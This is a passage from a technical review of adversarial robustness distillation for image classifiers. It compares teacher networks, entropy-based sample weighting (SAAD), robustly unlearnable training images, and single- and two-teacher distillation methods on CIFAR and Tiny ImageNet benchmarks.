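| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher, AutoAttack | Student, AutoAttack | Student's late fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson, WRN-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points |
| Rebuffi, WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points |
| Gowal, WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points |
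| Chen, WRN-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points |

TRADES without a teacher reached 46.46% in the same set-up. The student scored 2.4 points lower than this with the most robust teacher and almost six points higher with the least robust of the four. Lee and colleagues used the Chen network, which was trained by Low Temperature Distillation, as the common teacher when they compared ARD, IAD, RSLAD and AdaAD. It was the best of the 15 teachers on average over the six methods, so their comparison shows how the methods perform with an unusually suitable teacher.

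A gap in the number of parameters between teacher and student is not the main cause of the failures, because larger teachers did not generally produce less robust students. The students of the four WRN-28-10 teachers had average robust accuracies of 41.81% to 48.50%, while those of three WRN-70-16 teachers, which have seven times as many parameters, averaged 46.40% to 50.20%. One teacher was a ResNet-18, the same size as its students, which averaged 45.37%, below TRADES. Across all 15 teachers, the students' average has a correlation of only about 0.2 with the logarithm of the teacher's size, and about −0.3 with the teacher's own robust accuracy. These results do not rule out a gap in what the two networks have learned.

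### Overconfidence and adversarial variance

A teacher's confidence distinguished good teachers from bad ones much better than its size did. Lee and Chung measured confidence by the entropy of the teacher's output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and 2.30 when ten classes share it equally. On images altered to fool the student, the entropy was mostly close to zero for the Bartoldson and Gowal networks and covered a much wider range for the Rebuffi and Chen networks.

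IAD gives little protection against this. It relies less on the teacher only when the teacher assigns a low probability to the correct class, and the Bartoldson and Gowal networks classify about 99% of the student's attacked training images correctly. With either network as the teacher, students trained with IAD finished within 0.2 points of those trained with ARD.

To connect confidence with overfitting, Lee and Chung split the student's expected loss under attack into three parts. Let $\hat y$ be the student's probabilities for an attacked test image. They depend on the training set $D$, so a student trained on other images would give a different $\hat y$. Let $\bar y$ be the geometric mean of these outputs over many training sets, rescaled to add up to 1. Then

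$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(y,\hat y)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k y_k\log y_k\Big]}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k y_k\log\frac{y_k}{\bar y_k}\Big]}_{\text{bias}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\bar y\,\|\,\hat y)\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

With hard labels the noise is zero. The bias is the loss of the average student, and the adversarial variance measures how far students scatter around that average. Suppose two students trained on different halves of the data assign probabilities of 90% and 50% to "dog" for the same attacked photograph of a dog. The average student, which is their rescaled geometric mean, assigns 75%. The bias is $-\log 0.75 = 0.29$ and the variance is 0.11, which add up to the students' average cross-entropy of 0.40.

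Lee and Chung estimated the variance by training students on random halves of CIFAR-10. It was 0.006 with the Chen teacher, 0.027 with Rebuffi, 0.083 with Bartoldson and 0.306 with Gowal, which ranks the teachers in the same order as the late falls in the table. This agreement is not very surprising, because an overfitted student depends by definition on which images it trained on. In a more informative experiment, Lee and Chung mixed the hard label into the Rebuffi network's soft labels in increasing proportions, and the variance and overfitting both rose steadily. Only the confidence of the labels had changed, so it must have been the cause in this experiment.

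### Transferable samples and SAAD

The same paper also connects failure to a mismatch between attacks on the two networks. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ the one that attacks the teacher. Lee and Chung call an image a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

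A sample is transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's output closer to its output under its own attack than to its clean output. Suppose a teacher assigns 95% to "dog" for the clean image and 60% under an attack made against it. If the student's attack lowers the figure to 75%, the divergence is 0.23 from the clean output and 0.05 from the output under the teacher's own attack, so the sample is transferable. If it lowers the figure only to 90%, the divergences are 0.02 and 0.23, and the sample is not transferable. The teacher classifies the image correctly in both cases, so a sample can be transferable without fooling the teacher.

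The transferable share of the training set was 98% for the Chen teacher, 68% for Rebuffi, 20% for Bartoldson and 15% for Gowal. Across all 15 teachers, the correlation between this share and the students' average robust accuracy is about 0.94. But Lee and Chung measured the share with students that had already learned from each teacher. An overfitted student may produce attacks that exploit its own memorised quirks and have no effect on the teacher. A low share would then be a result of the student's overfitting.

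In a more direct test, they trained a student with the Bartoldson teacher for 90 epochs and then continued with either part or all of the data. Robust accuracy was 44.00% with only the 4,839 transferable images, 43.05% with only the other 45,161, and 44.42% with all of them. The transferable images helped more per image, since less than a tenth of the data did almost as well as the whole, but clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

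Their method, Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD), therefore keeps every image and changes the weights:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i,\delta_{S,i}), \qquad w_i = H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy and $L_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of AdaAD combined with IGDM. If the teacher assigns 99% probability to one of ten classes and spreads the rest evenly, the image gets about a twentieth of the weight it would get at 60%. Entropy serves as a proxy for transferability because testing transferability directly would require a separate attack on the large teacher for every image. Given one transferable and one non-transferable image, this imperfect proxy ranks them correctly 77% of the time.

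Lee and Chung also prove that transferability, measured as the left side of the inequality minus the right, is at least $H + \log m$, where $m$ is the smallest probability in $T(x+\delta_T)$. They note that this bound is uninformative when $m$ is tiny, but it can never show that an image's transferability is positive. With $K$ classes, $H$ is at most $\log K$ and $\log m$ is at most $-\log K$, so their sum is at most zero. The case for entropy weighting is therefore empirical.

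The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. IGDM was the best earlier method in each row. The Wang teachers are a WRN-70-16 for CIFAR-100 and a WRN-28-10 for Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset, student and teacher | TRADES, no teacher | IGDM | SAAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Bartoldson | 46.46% | 44.94% | 50.34% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, Gowal | 46.46% | 44.76% | 50.35% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2, Bartoldson | 46.50% | 43.57% | 49.88% |
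| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18, Wang | 22.32% | 24.81% | 27.58% |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18, Wang | 13.33% | 22.52% | 23.42% |

More than half of SAAD's gain on CIFAR-10 may come from averaging the student's parameters over the later epochs, which the IGDM runs in the table do not do. When Lee and Chung added the same averaging to every method, IGDM reached 48.18% with the Gowal teacher, which leaves 2.2 points of the gain to the weighting of images. Small image weights also reduce the total loss, which might restrain the student by itself. But weighting by the teacher's entropy on clean images gave only 47.85%, so it matters which images get the weight.

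With the Gowal teacher, SAAD had lower clean accuracy than IGDM (83.69% compared with 85.67%). A variant that also distils the teacher's clean outputs, mainly on the images with low weights, raised SAAD's clean accuracy to 86.39% and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Choosing a better teacher helps more than reweighting the images used with a bad one. RSLAD with the Chen network reached 52.21% robust accuracy without any weighting, and with a larger network from the same source, SAAD beat IGDM by just 0.14 points.

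### The robustly unlearnable set

Confident labels can harm a student even when they are nearly always right. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung trace the harm to the training images that all 60 of their networks of a given design misclassified under attack. They call these images the robustly unlearnable set. On CIFAR-10, the set ranged in size from 8,979 images for MobileNetV2 to 1,559 for WRN-34-10.

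The 60 networks came from plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with the four teachers in the first table, and the attack was 10-step PGD. Images that all 60 networks get right form the learnable set. For ResNet-18, the learnable set had 21,899 images and the unlearnable set had 5,217, so almost half of the training set was in neither. The unlearnable set grows with the perturbation budget. For ResNet-18, it had 38 images at 2/255, 642 at 4/255, and 7,865 at 10/255.

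If a network learned something useful from the unlearnable images, giving them wrong labels should make it perform worse. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels within the set, left all other labels correct, and trained a ResNet-18 with plain adversarial training. By the end of training, it fitted nearly 100% of the mislabelled images under attack, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it had with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images made it perform much worse. The network therefore memorises the unlearnable images late in training, and learns nothing from them that helps on the test set, even when their labels are correct.

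Overfitting also leaves accuracy on unattacked images largely intact. Between the best and last epochs of plain adversarial training, 10.2% of test images went from robust to not robust. The final network still classified more than 95% of these correctly without an attack, so it had mostly lost margin on them.

### A two-layer model of the failure

Lee and Chung prove that this mechanism operates in a simplified model. An image consists of $P$ patches, each a vector of $d$ numbers, and has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One patch carries the signal, which is $\alpha y u$ in a learnable image and $\alpha y v$ in an unlearnable one. Here $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions and $\alpha$ is the strength of the signal. The other patches contain random noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, that is unrelated to the label. The student has $m$ weight vectors $w_r$ and classifies by the sign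 of

$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{p=1}^{P} \langle w_r, x_p\rangle^3$$

The weight vectors must all stay perpendicular to $v$, so the student cannot detect the signal in an unlearnable image. The training attack can change only the signal patch, along its own direction, which reduces a learnable signal from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \varepsilon$. At test time, the attacker can change every number by up to $\varepsilon$.

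Both teachers in the model are robust, and both are confident and correct on learnable images, with $y f_T(X) \ge \Gamma$ for some large $\Gamma$. They differ on the unlearnable ones. The "bad" teacher can use $v$, so it is just as confident there. The "good" teacher cannot use $v$ either and has an output of exactly 0, which means 50% for each class. The bad teacher is therefore the better classifier. If $q$ is the teacher's probability for the correct class and $\tilde X$ is the attacked image, the student minimises

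$$q\,\ell\big(yf(\tilde X)\big) + (1-q)\,\ell\big(-yf(\tilde X)\big), \qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

Plain adversarial training is the case $q = 1$. Let $R$ be the share of new, learnable-type images that the trained student gets wrong under attack. Each of the two theorems describes a dichotomy, and both hold with high probability:

| Training | Condition | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | No unlearnable images | $R \le o(1)$ |
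| Plain adversarial training | A few unlearnable images | $R \ge \tfrac12 - o(1)$ |
| Distillation | Good teacher | $R \le o(1)$ |
| Distillation | Bad teacher | $R \ge \tfrac12 - o(1)$ |

$o(1)$ shrinks to zero as the model's dimensions grow, so the student is either almost perfect or no better than chance. It learns the useful direction $u$ in all four cases, with at least one weight along $u$ growing to the order of $1/\alpha$. The cases differ in the student's response to noise, $\langle w_r, x_{i,j}\rangle$, where $x_{i,j}$ is a noise patch of training image $i$. This response stays at roughly its initial size, $\sigma_0\sigma_n\sqrt d$, in the two successful cases, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the starting weights, but grows to order 1 for at least one unlearnable image in the other two.

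The proof tracks how the student's weights change during training. Because the student's output is a sum of cubes, each update is proportional to the square of the current response, so a component grows faster as it gets larger. The signal is stronger than the noise and nearly all images share it, so the component along $u$ grows first. With learning rate $\eta$, this takes about $1/(\eta\alpha^3\sigma_0)$ steps. The student then classifies the learnable images by a wide margin, and their gradients shrink.

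From then on, the outcome depends on the unlearnable images. The derivative of the loss with respect to $yf$ is $\sigma(yf) - q$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The student's output on an unlearnable image is still close to 0, where $\sigma$ is one half, so a hard label gives a derivative of about $-\tfrac12$, which pushes the student strongly towards the correct class. The bad teacher's label is confident enough to give almost the same derivative. But the student can't detect $v$, so it can fit the image only by aligning its weights with that image's noise. After about $N/(\eta\sigma_0\sigma_n^3 d^{3/2})$ steps, with $N$ training images, it has memorised the noise of at least one of them. An attacker can then add a small amount of this noise to a new image and overpower the signal.

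With the good teacher, $q$ is one half, so the derivative is 0 and training doesn't push the noise response steadily in one direction. This guarantee stops holding if training goes on long enough, but only well after memorisation happens in the other cases.

### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

Lee and Chung tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 by replacing up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images grew, robust test accuracy fell for plain adversarial training and for the Gowal network's student. The Chen network's student stayed stable and never fitted all of its training images, as expected if it had not learned from the unlearnable ones.

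They then trained ResNet-18 students with five methods and two teachers. The low-entropy teacher was a WRN-70-16 from Gowal's group with 66.10% robust accuracy and an average entropy of 0.06 on the unlearnable images. The high-entropy teacher was a WRN-34-20 trained by Low Temperature Distillation, with 57.71% robust accuracy and an entropy of 1.88. The table gives the students' accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training.

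| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

Changing the teacher moves average robust accuracy by almost ten points, while the best and worst methods with the same teacher are four to six points apart. Average clean accuracy hardly differs between the two teachers, at 84.33% and 85.10%. Much of the gap in robustness comes from late overfitting. The average student lost 7.23 points between its best epoch and its last with the low-entropy teacher, and 0.53 with the other. Stopping training at the best epoch would therefore shrink the gap under PGD from 12.5 points to 5.8.

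The resulting unlearnable-entropy criterion is to choose the teacher with the highest average entropy on the images that the student cannot learn. Finding the exact set of images takes 60 training runs, so Lee and Chung approximate it with one. They train a reference network by plain adversarial training, use it at its peak performance, and keep the training images that it gets wrong under attack. They then compute each candidate teacher's entropy on attacked versions of these images. Across 19 public teachers, the correlation between this entropy and the student's robust accuracy was above 0.9. Neither the teacher's clean accuracy nor its own robust accuracy predicted the student's robust accuracy.

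The criterion can't work alone, since a teacher that was equally unsure about every image would get the highest score and teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung avoided this by considering only teachers more robust than the student could become without a teacher. A teacher may also score high because its outputs are soft on all images. The Chen networks were trained with Low Temperature Distillation, which uses softened labels, so they are probably less confident about easy images too. Raising the temperature of a confident teacher's labels would be a simple way to test this, because it increases the entropy on all images without changing the order of the classes. If that helped as much as a high-entropy teacher does, uncertainty about the unlearnable images in particular would matter less than the theory implies.

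### How well the explanation holds up

The theorems assume conditions far from those of real training. The dimension $d$ has to exceed the square of the number of training images, which is 2.5 billion for CIFAR-10, but a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values. The number of unlearnable images can't exceed the logarithm of $d$, which is about 22 even at that size, but ResNet-18 has 5,217. The theorems also assume that the student is completely blind to a feature from the start, which a real ResNet-18 is not. Lee and Chung saw the same pattern of memorisation and collapse in a simulation with 200 images and $d = 100$, well outside the required range, so the mechanism may not depend on the exact conditions. However, the simulated student was still blind to $v$ by design.

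Results at smaller perturbation budgets fit this explanation well. At 8/255, the students of the four teachers in the first table range from 41.85% to 55.47% robust accuracy, a spread of 13.6 points. The spread falls to 6.6 points at 4/255, where far fewer images are unlearnable, and to 2.0 points at 2/255, where almost none are. Robust overfitting may also be milder at small budgets for other reasons, so these results support the explanation but don't rule out others.

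The claim that the student lacks the capacity to learn these images is less well supported. Lee and Chung infer it from the fact that larger networks have smaller unlearnable sets, but they measure success on training images, which a large network might already have memorised by its best epoch. In their own shuffled-label test, even a ResNet-18 could eventually fit these images with arbitrary labels.

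Self-distillation is a cleaner test because the teacher and student have the same capacity. Lee and Chung took two teachers from a single run of plain adversarial training on a ResNet-18, one from its best epoch and one from its last, and used ARD to train new ResNet-18s on their outputs. The best-epoch teacher suppressed overfitting, while the last-epoch teacher made it worse. The last-epoch teacher can't have relied on features the student couldn't learn, so its confidence about difficult images must have come largely from memorising them. This supports the claim that confident labels cause the damage, but it also shows that a teacher can cause it without the superior features that the bad teacher in the model has.

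There is less evidence beyond CIFAR-10, and it is more mixed. Lee and Chung found 6,867 unlearnable CIFAR-100 images for ResNet-18 and 25,391 unlearnable images among the 100,000 Tiny ImageNet training images for PreActResNet-18, but they demonstrate the link between entropy and student robustness only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD's student reached 23.15% robust accuracy with the Wang teacher, which itself reaches 42.66%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, AdaAD's student had reached 27.81% with a teacher at 30.57%, so the stronger teacher again produced the weaker student. On average, however, the six existing methods did about as well with the Wang teacher as TRADES did without a teacher.

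On Tiny ImageNet, the six methods averaged 20.7%, well above the 13.33% for TRADES in the same tests and the 16.60% that Wang and Liu measured. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* nevertheless counts this teacher among the ineffective ones. A quarter of Tiny ImageNet's training images are unlearnable, so a confident teacher should do great harm. This teacher may be less confident, since it withstands attack on only 31.30% of test images. The paper leaves ImageNet to future work.

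Another form of self-distillation needs no earlier training run. Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, started from the observation that an adversarially trained ResNet-18 tends to be unsure about the images it gets wrong, whereas a conventionally trained one is often confident about them. In their method, ADR, the teacher is a running average of the student's own weights. Its probabilities $T(x)$ for the clean image, softened by a temperature that falls during training, are mixed with the hard label $y$:

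$$\lambda_x\, T(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\, y, \qquad \lambda_x = \lambda - \big(\max_k T_k(x) - T_y(x)\big)$$

The result replaces the hard label in both the attack and the loss. The general weight $\lambda$ rises as the average network improves. ADR sets $\lambda_x$ to 0 when the formula gives a negative value. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack without and with ADR.

| Dataset and base method | Best epoch | Last epoch |
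|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 48.81% → 50.38% | 43.19% → 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10% → 51.02% | 48.17% → 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 24.95% → 26.87% | 19.66% → 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71% → 26.42% | 23.78% → 25.15% |
| Tiny ImageNet, plain adversarial training | 18.06% → 19.46% | 15.86% → 18.83% |

ADR reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. When added to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it cuts the drop in robust accuracy late in training from 5.6 points to 3.2. This agrees with the claim that less confident labels protect a student, and ADR produces those labels without a second network.

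On the hardest images, however, ADR does the opposite of what the entropy criterion implies. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9. If the average network assigns 80% to the correct class, the training target for that class is 82%. If it assigns 5% to the correct class and 90% to a wrong one, $\lambda_x$ drops to 0.05 and the target rises to 95%. Wu and colleagues designed this correction to keep the correct class the most probable, but it makes the labels most confident on the images where the student is most mistaken. ADR works despite this, so softer labels on the remaining images probably help as well. The correction may also be one reason some overfitting remains. A version of ADR that kept its labels uncertain on the hardest images could test this.

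## Two teachers at once, one clean and one robust

Several methods train a student with both a clean teacher, which is accurate on ordinary images, and a robust teacher, which gives more dependable targets on attacked ones. This usually raises clean accuracy. Robust accuracy can go up or down, depending largely on how much influence each teacher has. Averaging the two accuracies can hide a large loss of robustness.

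### Two teachers and averaged weights

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, used two teachers to reduce robust overfitting. In their example code, a ResNet-18 student learns from two other ResNet-18s, one trained conventionally and one adversarially. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, they suspected that a network overfits partly because it fits the adversarial examples from early in training too closely. Their loss adds a distillation term for each teacher to the usual adversarial training loss:

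$$a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'), y\big) + b\,D_{\mathrm{robust}} + c\,D_{\mathrm{clean}}$$

Each $D$ measures how far the student's output is from one teacher's, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights. Chen and colleagues kept a running average of the student's weights, starting at the first cut in the learning rate, and used the averaged network as the final model. They reported gains over adversarial training of 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy and 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy, across five datasets and several training methods.

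*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) reran the recipe on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.67 / 47.35 | 84.91 / 41.42 |
| Robust teacher | 82.89 / 48.76 | 85.49 / 46.33 |
| Robust teacher with tuned labels | 84.26 / 49.05 | 84.47 / 48.80 |
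| Both teachers and weight averaging | 85.06 / 49.98 | 85.52 / 49.89 |

With the robust teacher alone, robust accuracy falls by 2.4 points late in training, instead of 5.9. Adding the clean teacher and weight averaging removes almost all of the remaining drop and raises clean accuracy at the best epoch by 2.2 points.

Chen and colleagues had found both additions essential for preventing overfitting, but the third row shows that one robust teacher can nearly prevent it alone. Dong and colleagues argue that an attack makes an image more ambiguous while its hard label stays the same, which has the same effect as mislabelling some of the training data. They therefore chose the temperature of the robust teacher's labels and their weight relative to the hard labels by testing which combination best predicted the correct classes of attacked validation images. This gave a temperature of 1.47 and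 a weight of 0.8, whereas Chen and colleagues had suggested 2 and 0.5.

The full recipe still beats the tuned single teacher by 0.8 points on clean images and 0.9 under AutoAttack. Dong and colleagues added the clean teacher and the averaging together, so we can't tell from the table which one helped, but the averaging clearly matters. When they changed only the averaging settings, the full recipe's best robust accuracy fell to about 49.0%, no higher than with the tuned robust teacher alone. On SVHN, the recipe raised robust accuracy at the last epoch from 39.77% to 46.46%, but accuracy at the best epoch barely changed, from 47.83% to 47.88%.

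### A separate teacher for each kind of image

Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD), presented at the ECCV conference in 2022, assigns clean images to the clean teacher and attacked images to the robust one. Zhao, Wang and Wei (2023), in *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, developed it into a balanced version, B-MTARD. Both methods start from the loss

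$$w_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_c(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + w_r\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_r(x')\,\|\,S(x')\big)$$

where $T_c$ is the clean teacher, $T_r$ the robust teacher, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_r$ add up to 1. The student sees the hard label only through the PGD attack that produces $x'$.

The two teachers can push the student in opposite directions. Suppose there are two classes, and the student assigns 85% to "dog" for both the clean and the attacked version of a photograph. The clean teacher assigns 98% to "dog" for the clean version, and the robust teacher assigns 75% for the attacked one. Each teacher pushes a student logit by the teacher's probability for that class minus the student's, so the clean teacher pushes the "dog" logit up and the robust teacher pushes it down.

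| Teacher | Probability of dog | Push on the dog logit | Push on the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98% | +0.13 | −0.13 |
| Robust | 75% | −0.10 | +0.10 |

If the student keeps its two outputs equal, they settle at the weighted average of its teachers' probabilities. This average is 86.5% with equal weights, 93.4% with a weight of 0.8 on the clean teacher, and 79.6% with a weight of 0.8 on the robust teacher.

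The student could also match both teachers by outputting 98% on the clean version and 75% on the attacked one. Its output would then change by 23 percentage points within the perturbation budget. TRADES penalises such a change and RSLAD discourages it by using the same soft label for both versions, but the two-teacher loss rewards it. This may be one reason students of two teachers tend to lose robustness.

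### Balancing confidence and learning speed

Even with equal weights, the more confident teacher has more influence. Zhao and colleagues define a teacher's knowledge scale as $\log K - H(T)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $H(T)$ is the entropy of the teacher's output. It is zero for a uniform distribution and 2.30 for a hard label with ten classes. An untrained student's output is nearly uniform, so the knowledge scale is also roughly the student's initial loss against that teacher. On CIFAR-10 it was 2.25 for the clean ResNet-56 teacher and 1.34 for the robust WRN-34-10. The measure reflects only confidence, so a teacher that is always certain gets the highest score even if all its predictions are wrong.

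B-MTARD changes the teachers' temperatures until their entropies match. After each batch, it updates the clean teacher's temperature by

$$\tau_c \leftarrow \tau_c - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}\big(H(T_c) - H(T_r)\big)$$

and moves the robust teacher's temperature in the opposite direction. This works because entropy never falls as temperature rises. Zhao and colleagues prove this by showing that the derivative of entropy is never negative, and their formula simplifies to the variance of the logits, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, divided by $\tau^3$.

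In most of the experiments, both temperatures start at 1, the lowest value allowed, so the clean teacher's labels have to become softer because the robust teacher's can't become sharper. By the end of training on CIFAR-10, the knowledge scales were 1.25 and 1.32. In the dog example, a temperature of about 3.5 would lower the clean teacher's 98% to 75% and remove the conflict. With more classes, though, teachers with equal entropy can still disagree about which wrong classes are likely.

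The student may also learn from one teacher faster than from the other. MTARD and B-MTARD both track this by dividing each teacher's current loss by its value on the first batch, which gives relative losses $\tilde L_c$ and $\tilde L_r$. The target weight for the robust teacher is

$$\frac{\tilde L_r^{\,\beta}}{\tilde L_c^{\,\beta} + \tilde L_r^{\,\beta}}$$

with the remainder going to the clean teacher. If the clean loss has fallen to 20% of its initial value and the robust loss only to 60%, the robust teacher's target weight is 0.75 at the usual setting of $\beta = 1$, and 0.99 at $\beta = 4$. The actual weight moves 2.5% of the way to its target after each batch, so it would rise from 0.50 to about 0.73 in 100 batches.

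Zhao and colleagues scored each variant by the average of its clean accuracy and its accuracy under 20-step PGD. With fixed, equal weights, two teachers scored about 68.2%, below the 69.0% that RSLAD reached with one. Adjusting the weights, as MTARD does, raised the score to 69.1%. Adjusting only the temperatures gave 69.6%, and adjusting both gave 69.9%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from softening the clean teacher's labels, which Chen and Lee had found useful with a clean teacher alone. Replacing the ResNet-56 clean teacher with a larger, more accurate one lowered the score to 69.1%.

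### What a single score can hide

Zhao and colleagues also selected each network's best checkpoint by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy. The next table adds the harmonic mean, $2cr/(c+r)$ for clean accuracy $c$ and robust accuracy $r$, which falls more sharply when one of the two is low. The students are ResNet-18s, or PreActResNet-18s for Tiny ImageNet.

| Dataset and method | Clean | AutoAttack | Average | Harmonic mean |
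|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 83.00% | 49.03% | 66.0 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-10, RSLAD | 83.99% | 50.98% | 67.5 | 63.4 |
| CIFAR-10, MTARD | 87.36% | 46.18% | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| CIFAR-10, B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% | 67.8 | 61.7 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 57.75% | 23.26% | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| CIFAR-100, RSLAD | 58.25% | 26.50% | 42.4 | 36.4 |
| CIFAR-100, B-MTARD | 65.08% | 23.98% | 44.5 | 35.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, TRADES | 48.45% | 16.66% | 32.6 | 24.8 |
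| Tiny ImageNet, ARD | 53.22% | 19.91% | 36.6 | 29.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet, B-MTARD | 56.81% | 17.71% | 37.3 | 27.0 |

B-MTARD has the highest average of clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets, which Zhao and colleagues describe as state-of-the-art performance. But on CIFAR-10 it is 3.5 points less robust than RSLAD and 1.6 points less robust than TRADES. Its average there is 0.3 points higher than RSLAD's, entirely because of its clean accuracy. If robust accuracy counted for 55% of the score instead of 50%, RSLAD would score higher. The discrepancy is larger with a MobileNetV2 student, where B-MTARD's average is 0.1 points higher than RSLAD's but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 5.7 points lower. Even a conventionally trained ResNet-18 with no robustness averages 47.3 on CIFAR-10.

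The case for two teachers is stronger when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, B-MTARD beats TRADES on both clean and robust accuracy, with clean accuracy 7.3 and 8.4 points higher. It is still less robust than the best single-teacher method on each dataset, but some users might accept losing 2.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 to gain 6.8 points of clean accuracy. B-MTARD also improves on MTARD on both measures for all three datasets, so the temperature balancing does more than trade one kind of accuracy for the other.

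On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD was 0.6 points more robust than TRADES under one of the two 20-step PGD attacks, but less robust under AutoAttack. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) likewise describes MTARD as accurate on clean images but seldom the most robust method. The paper reports higher clean and robust accuracy from using more teachers with different architectures and kinds of adversarial training.

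### Adding an information bottleneck

Takahashi and colleagues combined two teachers with a method based on the information bottleneck. The bottleneck principle is to find an internal representation $Z$ of the input $X$ that keeps what is useful for predicting the label $Y$ and discards the rest:

$$\max\; I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is hard to compute for a large network, so an earlier single-teacher method, Information Bottleneck Distillation (IBD), replaces the term for keeping useful information with matching a robust teacher's soft labels, and the compression term with matching that teacher's internal features. Matching features makes sense as a replacement for compression only if the teacher's features already exclude the fragile details of the image.

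Takahashi and colleagues' first version, Double Distillation, adds a clean teacher's soft labels for clean images. The student minimises

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x), T_c(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'), T_r(x')\big) + \beta\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\big\|t_i(x') - s_j(x')\big\|^2$$

Here $t_i$ and $s_j$ are features from layer $i$ of the robust teacher and layer $j$ of the student, converted to a comparable form. The learned weights $A_{ij}$ set how strongly each pair of layers is pushed to match. The usual settings are $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.8$, so the robust teacher's labels count nine times as much as the clean teacher's. The second version, Joint Distillation, also matches the clean teacher's features on clean images.

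They trained a PreActResNet-18 student. On CIFAR-10 both teachers were WRN-34-10s.

| Dataset and method | Clean | AutoAttack | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, plain adversarial training | 83.40% | 47.76% | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10, RSLAD | 83.40% | 51.49% | 63.7 |
| CIFAR-10, B-MTARD | 89.52% | 45.12% | 60.0 |
| CIFAR-10, IBD | 83.62% | 51.78% | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% | 64.0 |
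| CIFAR-10, Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% | 64.2 |
| CIFAR-100, plain adversarial training | 56.21% | 25.48% | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-100, RSLAD | 58.05% | 28.39% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-100, B-MTARD | 65.25% | 23.06% | 34.1 |
| CIFAR-100, IBD | 58.28% | 29.04% | 38.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Double Distillation | 59.09% | 28.26% | 38.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Joint Distillation | 59.45% | 28.79% | 38.8 |

(The published harmonic mean for RSLAD on CIFAR-10 is 62.91, but its two accuracies give 63.67.)

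In these tests, B-MTARD is less robust than plain adversarial training on both datasets. Zhao and colleagues found the opposite, but their plain baseline reached only 43.49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about four points lower than the plain baseline here.

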